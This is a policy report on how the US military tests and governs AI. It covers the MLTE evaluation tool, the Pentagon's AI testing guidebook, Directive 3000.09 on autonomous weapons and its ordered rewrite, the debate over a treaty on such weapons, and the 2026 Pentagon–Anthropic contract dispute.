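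The public evidence for MLTE is limited. In 2023 Maffey and colleagues wrote that they had not yet completed an empirical evaluation and planned to interview practitioners. In August 2024 Lewis, one of the tool's developers, told a defence industry conference that AI2C used MLTE in developing its models, "with very positive feedback and results", but she gave no figures. Other reports of user feedback from that year credited MLTE with catching failures early, but they also included no figures.

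The tool is clearly still being developed. The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) announced its release in October 2024 in *New SEI Tool Enhances Machine Learning Model Test and Evaluation*, and AI2C researchers joined SEI staff on a podcast about it in March 2025. Version 2.0.0 appeared that May on PyPI, the public index of Python software, and on 28 May the SEI announced major new features in the updated tool and process. Five more versions had come out by February 2026, and the documentation has since reached version 2.6.0. Dotterrer describes the SEI as the team now developing the tool.

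The most substantial recent work is Lewis, Ozkaya and colleagues' *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components* (2026). Maffey, by then listed at Carnegie Mellon, was a co-author. The team collected 163 quality attributes from international standards and two earlier studies, merged duplicates, and discarded those that a developer could not test on the machine-learning component alone. The remaining 30 attributes now organise MLTE's requirements and its catalogue. The team dropped "trustworthiness" because they concluded that it was a composite of several other attributes, so engineers have no separate test for it.

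In August and September 2025, 22 practitioners from a government technology centre, a research institute and a large company took part in a survey. When asked what they usually test or should test, they mentioned accuracy far more than anything else, at about 19 percent of all answers. All 22 agreed that considering a wider set of attributes helps to find more problems before a system goes into use.

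This is better evidence of the problem than of MLTE's ability to fix it. The participants were a small invited group, and they gave opinions about quality attributes in general. A study of how people use the attributes within MLTE is still future work. A stronger study would compare similar projects with and without MLTE, counting the faults each team caught before fielding, the faults it missed and the hours it spent. It would also help settle whether early checks save time.

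### Language models

MLTE predates the Pentagon's rush to give its staff chatbots, and the early papers concern models that classify or predict. In principle, MLTE can also evaluate language models, because a team can write any function as a measurement. Participants in the 2025 survey thought 70 percent of the attributes they named applied to both kinds of model.

The remaining attributes still matter. Participants connected seven attributes mainly with language models, including confabulation (making things up), controllability and the filtering of unsafe output. None of the seven appears under its own name among the 30 in the new quality model, although a team could test some of them under headings such as correctness. One participant pointed to a more basic problem: developers seldom know what text a commercial language model was trained on, so they can't be sure that the text didn't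 include the test questions. Checking a written summary is also harder than checking whether a picture shows a truck, because there is often no single right answer to compare the summary with.

### How far MLTE covers the five principles

MLTE helps most with traceability. The Negotiation Card records where the data came from and how it was labelled, and the software stores the requirements and test results. An investigator could use these records to find out what a team knew about a model's weaknesses when it delivered the model.

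It also suits the reliability principle, since the card records what the system is for and a team can rerun the same tests after each update. But checking whether a model still works a year after fielding requires someone to keep collecting new data from the field.

Its support for the equitable principle depends on who is involved. The garden-section test would find a recogniser's weakness in snow only if someone thought to check for it. In the 2025 survey, the attributes grouped under responsible AI, including fairness, had the most mixed ratings, and more participants rated them unimportant to test than any other group of attributes. Lewis and colleagues suggest that people may find such tests too difficult for the benefit, or assume that someone else deals with the problem when preparing the data.

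Even the definitions leave gaps for military use. The attribute for health and safety covers risks to "system users". The people most at risk from a targeting error are not users, so a team would have to cover them under the much vaguer heading of risks to society. The sample Negotiation Card has a similar gap. It describes a model that searches recordings for the voice of a person of interest, and it lists extra work for analysts as the risk of a false match. The card doesn't mention the risk to the person wrongly matched, though it has a field for other risks.

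MLTE barely addresses the remaining two principles, responsible and governable. The card can show what people agreed to, but not who is accountable for a strike. The quality model includes "monitorability", which means producing data that an operator could act on, but it has no attribute for the off switch that the governable principle requires. The model was limited to attributes that developers can test on the component alone, whereas the off switch and the soldier who decides when to use it are part of the whole system.

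### The SEI's wider guidance

Other SEI work deals more directly with these human questions. Its staff helped the Defense Innovation Unit write responsible AI guidelines in 2021, which set out questions for companies and their government customers to answer during planning, development and deployment. The institute has also made human-centred AI, the design of systems around the people who use them, one of its main research areas. In 2023 it worked with the Pentagon's research and engineering office to set up a centre for measuring calibrated trust.

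That centre also studies how much people rely on a system, which MLTE leaves out. Calibrated trust depends on this as well as on how good the system is. A recogniser may pass every test and still be dangerous if its operators stop checking its outputs, or useless if they ignore them. To measure reliance, researchers have to watch people use the system, including when it is wrong.

No public source appears to link AI2C to the guidelines, the human-centred research or the trust centre. AI2C and the SEI were at the same university and built MLTE together, but the Army centre was not necessarily a partner in the institute's other work. Barnes, who called for metrics that would make the principles usable, had an obvious interest in this work, but there is no public record of him taking part.

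### The Pentagon's own guidebook

In February 2025 the Department of Defense published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) for government test teams. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building a system. Operational testing comes later, when ordinary troops try the system in realistic conditions. The guidebook is advisory. CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre, explained in a webinar that instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, while guidebooks help them work out how to do it.

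The guidebook and MLTE both call for early testing and testable requirements. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards the builder for catching every attack, the model will be trained to raise the alarm at the slightest hint of one, until soldiers can no longer use it. Developers cannot fix this alone, since only commanders know how many false alarms they would accept to detect one more attack. MLTE's negotiations are meant to give developers that kind of information.

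The department is also wary of generic scores such as accuracy, which can mislead. MLTE's voice-matching card sets a goal of over 90 percent accuracy. If one recording in a hundred belongs to the person of interest, a model that never flags anyone would meet that goal with 99 percent accuracy.

The guidebook addresses worst cases more fully than MLTE. A flower app with 90 percent accuracy in every section could pass MLTE's sample test even if it failed every time a shadow fell across a petal. Testers of an aircraft can try it at several speeds and reasonably assume that it behaves similarly at the speeds in between, apart from a few known exceptions such as the sound barrier. Testers of machine-learning models cannot assume this, because a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different answer, and failures can be scattered between the conditions they tested. The department therefore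 recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, testers should search for failures as an enemy would, using the result of each test to choose the next.

It also covers more of the governable principle by calling for test teams to assess the means of switching a system off and look for ways it might misbehave. One design it discusses, called runtime assurance, pairs a capable but erratic model with a simpler, more dependable one. A monitor switches between them as the system runs. This design also needs testing, because the monitor can choose wrongly or switch too late. The department lists measures of users' trust calibration and automation bias, but calls methods for assessing human-machine teams incomplete. It describes the testing of generative AI as "still in its infancy" and leaves a fuller treatment to later editions.

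MLTE and the guidebook fit together fairly well. A developer could use MLTE to agree on requirements and hand over evidence, and government testers could use the guidebook's methods to attack the result. The guidebook does not list the 2023 MLTE paper in its references, so the resemblance probably comes from shared engineering ideas.

### Cuts to the operational test office

Evidence from developers needs independent checks, and the Pentagon has weakened one of them. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and that the change would save more than $300 million a year. The office approves test plans for major programmes and reports the results to Congress. The armed services still carry out most of the tests themselves.

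The cuts did not affect MLTE, and the guidebook came from a different office, which handles developmental testing. Supporters could argue that better early testing makes a large office for testing at the end less necessary. In 2024, Lewis had proposed extending MLTE through contractor, developmental and operational testing, partly to avoid unnecessary operational tests. If a contractor has already shown with good data that a model works despite blur, the Army gains little by repeating the test.

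But her plan relied on government testers being able to rerun and extend the contractor's tests. With fewer people to do that or to question the plan, officials have to accept more of the developer's evidence without checking it, including the choice of requirements, pictures and passing conditions. The blurred-flower test shows how much such a choice can matter. A reviewer who asked why there were only 50 pictures would quickly catch the problem, but only if someone were still assigned to review the test.

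## Human control over the use of force

A good test can show how often a weapon picks the wrong target, but not whether a machine should pick targets at all. The Pentagon's main policy on that question, Directive 3000.09, permits autonomous weapons on certain conditions, including realistic testing and approval by senior officials. Human rights groups consider the conditions too weak and want a treaty. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive.

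### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let a weapon's commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The directive does not define "appropriate". A government paper from 2018, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

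The Congressional Research Service explains that human judgment over the use of force concerns how, when, where and why people use a weapon, and does not require manual control, although news reports often suggest that it does. The judgment also does not have to come at the moment of firing.

The rules that apply depend on who selects the target. If the task force's vehicle recogniser only sorts pictures for an analyst, it is not a weapon and the directive does not cover it. If it runs on an armed drone and suggests trucks to an operator, who chooses which to attack, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the drone can choose and attack a truck by itself after launch, it is autonomous, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. An operator may select a whole group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but an order to attack any tank of a certain model leaves the selection to the machine.

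Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons need realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. They must complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If they cannot, they must end the attack or get more input from the operator. Testers also have to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms, as Easley wanted in 2019, and then check that each change has not damaged the weapon's safety features. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Hegseth halved in 2025, oversees the standards for much of this work.

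The directive requires developers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not to the lowest possible level, while the weapon still achieves its mission. It gives no numerical threshold for either "acceptable" or "appropriate".

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree to the first approval. They check that the design leaves room for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that the test plans are adequate. For the second approval, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the developers must have shown that the controls, training and tests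 meet the standard. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If the developers later make a substantial change to its algorithms, targets or intended surroundings, it must go through both reviews again.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from the other rules:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against very fast or massed attacks, and that target only equipment;
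- supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting only equipment;
- weapons that act on equipment without lethal or physical force, for example by jamming it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need".

### What changed in January 2023

In *NOTEWORTHY*, Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the original 2012 directive, described the 2023 version as its first major update (Scharre, 2023). But Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the revision, told reporters that it made "minor clarifications and refinements", according to Inside Defense. Breaking Defense reported that the directive grew from 15 pages to 24, adding a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review and a working group to support the reviewers.

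The most important addition for responsible AI was the five ethical principles, which did not exist in 2012. The directive reprints them in full and applies them to AI in weapons from design to use. Senior reviewers must confirm before development that a weapon's makers have plans to follow the principles, and before fielding that its use will be consistent with them. The principles are therefore part of a review that can stop a weapon. Reviewers working from the 2023 text are still supposed to ask about unintended bias, regardless of Hegseth's view of the word "equitable".

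The directive requires the CDAO and the research under secretary to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". Barnes wanted the same thing a year later, which suggests the work had made little progress.

### The order to rewrite it

Trump gave the order on 5 June 2026 in a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. The Pentagon had 90 days to update the directive and must review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and no revised text appears to have become public by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished a version without releasing it. Congress may know more, since the law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

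According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the update is meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. That is a different standard from human judgment, because a machine could follow its orders and still attack something that no person had looked at. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a quick rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

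The new rules will matter more if Hegseth's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command succeed. The proposed headquarters would combine the military's scattered drone programmes and begin operating by October 2027, according to a memo obtained by Vincent and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Its mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems quickly and in large numbers. Under the 2023 directive, its commander could use autonomous weapons only in the ways their designers, testers and reviewers had provided for.

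### The centre's connection to the directive

The directive's provisions do not mention AI2C. The under secretary for policy's office produced the revision, and Deputy Secretary Hicks approved it. The working group on autonomous weapons has members from the CDAO, the Joint Staff and several of the Secretary's offices, but none from the Army or the other services. According to his biography, Barnes helped the Pentagon's Autonomy Community of Interest, but that body coordinates research and did not write the directive. AI2C could still have commented on a draft, as many offices do.

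The directive's effect on AI2C is much clearer. It requires the Secretary of the Army to ensure that the Army designs its weapons to allow human judgment, tests them, trains their operators, and submits the weapons for senior review where necessary. These duties cover AI2C's work on Army weapons.

However, much of what the centre builds might never reach the senior reviewers. Prototypes often come before formal development, which starts after the preliminary design review or, in large programmes, at an equivalent milestone. Exercises and experiments such as Project Convergence do not count as fielding. But the Army would need approval before a unit took an armed autonomous prototype into a real operation, because that would be fielding.

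A later link came through Matty, who led the CDAO for much of 2025, more than two years after the revision. The CDAO issues guidance on testing AI in weapons.

### What trust requires of soldiers

Christopher Lowrance, AI2C's chief autonomous systems engineer, co-wrote the Army War College monograph *Trusting AI* (2023) with the ethicist Anthony Pfaff and two other researchers. The monograph examines AI in targeting in detail, drawing on two years of exercises in which the XVIII Airborne Corps used commercial AI to find targets in imagery. At one of these exercises, in 2020, the corps commander asked, "How do I trust this system?" The views in the monograph are the researchers' own.

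They saw a conflict between speed and control. When people hand control to a machine, they also give up some responsibility, which makes it harder to hold anyone to account and gives others reason to distrust both the machine and its users. But if two armies have similar equipment, the one that finds and strikes targets faster wins. Soldiers will therefore be tempted to rely on the machine even when doing so is riskier.

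In the researchers' view, trust required a system to work at least as well as people alone, behave predictably and act for reasons people can understand. Operators also need to know what it is doing and what data it learned from. Commanders should watch it perform in conditions like those of the mission, then decide how much control to give it based on the risk.

The military profession has to train and certify people to do this, and the public must be able to trust the profession to act on its values. Expertise is a particular difficulty because most knowledge of AI is in companies and universities, whereas in the race to build the atomic bomb the expertise was inside the government. The monograph's main personnel recommendations were to create new skill identifiers (codes that mark a soldier's special qualifications), a technology corps and more flexible staffing rules. These fit well with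 AI2C's training programmes, and in 2025 the Army created a specialty and an officer field for AI.

The researchers were also optimistic about AI. They argued that faster and more precise fire could help commanders defeat the enemy, spare civilians and protect their own troops, aims that commanders usually have to trade off against each other. This is plausible if the target is correct, but if a truck has been wrongly identified as a target, greater precision makes the strike more likely to kill the people in it.

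By March 2026, Lowrance was a deputy department head at West Point. In *AI at West Point* (Inside West Point, 2026), he and Brigadier General Shane Reeves discussed how to balance reliance on technology with critical thinking. Pfaff had by then worked on the same problem for several years.

### Why a reliable model is not enough

*From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, August 2026) argued that the usual evidence of reliability suits only some military AI. When a model identifies a vehicle, someone can in principle check the answer and retrain the model if it was wrong. When a model predicts what an enemy commander intends or recommends a plan, there may be no right answer to check against. A plan's outcome may not show whether it was a good recommendation, since the best plan available can fail and one based on a coincidence in the data can succeed.

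Pfaff cites the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention to it. In a hypothetical example, an early version of the vehicle recogniser makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 identifications and a wary operator catches 40 of them, so 10 get through. A better version makes only 20 mistakes, but the operator has grown used to correct answers and catches just 5, so 15 get through. A better model could therefore produce a worse result, and testing the model alone would not reveal the problem.

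Pfaff proposes judging the whole team of people and machines by its "fit" with its surroundings. Commanders would ask, over many rounds of decisions, whether the team notices what matters, explains it plausibly and corrects itself as conditions change. He compares the team to predators, which survive without catching everything they chase.

This is a sensible way to judge a planning staff, but it suits lethal force less well. A predator that misses goes hungry itself, whereas a mistaken strike harms other people. A commander making the first decision also has no earlier rounds to learn from, and the directive requires evidence before a system is fielded. Pfaff accepts that conventional measures of reliability work for models that classify vehicles. His argument is therefore best taken as an addition to those measures, particularly for AI that advises commanders.

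### The case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force and to ban machines that target people. Supporters argue that the law of war requires judgments that a machine cannot make. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians and from fighters who are surrendering, and weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. If a machine gets this wrong, it may be impossible to blame anyone fairly, because the commander did not choose the target and the programmer never saw it.

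Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an "inadequate response" to these problems and criticised the Pentagon's secrecy. In 2019 the Congressional Research Service knew of no weapon that had gone through senior review since 2012. When Human Rights Watch and others asked about this in January 2023, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The Pentagon was no more forthcoming that autumn, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). There may have been no reviews because nobody proposed a weapon that needed one, or because officials classified such weapons as exempt, but outsiders cannot tell which.

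The group's partners at the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic went further, warning in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* that the directive could make these weapons easier to develop because it gives developers a route to approval. The case for a treaty also grew stronger in 2026, when the President ordered a rewrite of the American safeguards in 90 days, which he could not do to a treaty. A treaty could also bind other countries, whereas the directive does not restrain Russia or China.

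American officials reply that existing law governs autonomous weapons and that autonomy can save lives. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2018 government paper arguing that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Officials also say that the United States may have to build autonomous weapons if its rivals do. Such weapons could work where an enemy has jammed the radio links that remote operators need. In 2023 the State Department offered a political declaration on responsible military AI, and 58 states had endorsed it by November 2024.

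The argument from accuracy is strong but incomplete, because a semi-autonomous missile that guides itself to a target chosen by a person can be just as accurate. Officials also need to show that letting the machine choose the target saves lives, and their test results are mostly secret. The treaty's supporters have a practical problem because the main talks, held under a UN convention on conventional weapons since 2014, work by consensus. About 30 countries have called for a ban, but the countries investing most in these weapons, including the United States, Russia and China, have resisted a binding agreement.

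### Whether judgment before activation counts as control

Much of the disagreement is about when a person must exercise judgment. Suppose a commander sends a drone to patrol a valley for six hours and attack any enemy tank it finds. Under the directive, the commander may have exercised enough judgment by choosing the place, the time and the kind of target. A treaty supporter would say that nobody judged the attack itself, which might come five hours later, when refugees are walking beside the tank.

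The answer probably depends on how much can change between activation and attack. Once someone turns on a ship's gun that shoots down missiles over empty sea, there is little left to judge, but there is far more when a weapon is used in a valley with a road through it. The directive limits each attack to the time and area that the commander intended, but it sets no maximum for either. A treaty could set one, though this would not satisfy people who think it is always wrong for a machine to choose to kill a person.

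It is also unclear how much control a last-moment human decision provides. If the vehicle recogniser suggests a target every minute and the operator accepts them all, the machine is in practice selecting the targets, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from senior review. CSIS recommends treating the software that selects targets as part of the weapon, which would bring more of these systems under the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* favours a smaller update to the existing definitions. Under either approach, requiring human approval will do little unless the Pentagon also measures how often operators reject bad suggestions.

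### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon wanted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to accept contract changes that would remove safeguards against using them in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic refused, and in February and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls "unprecedented coercive actions", including designating the company a supply-chain risk.

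Courts have since ruled differently on two such designations, made under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings concern how the government may treat a supplier and do not address how autonomous a weapon may be.

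The Pentagon reasonably worries about depending on a company that could change or withdraw a model during a war. NSPM-11 addresses this by requiring contracts that stop suppliers from disabling important systems without federal approval. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* says the terms also cover material modifications. The Pentagon can also argue that voters did not choose Anthropic to make defence policy.

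Refusing to sell a product for a particular use is different from switching it off in battle. Anthropic's condition was stricter than the directive, which allows fully autonomous weapons after review. If the Pentagon had no plans to use such weapons, accepting the condition would have had little practical effect. Its objection makes more sense if it was defending a principle or expects to use them later.

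Congress could set a limit that neither a company nor a Secretary could change alone. It already requires notice of any waiver under the directive and a yearly report on autonomous weapons through 2029. In June 2026 Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Congress was still considering safeguards in late October, according to NPR's *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026).
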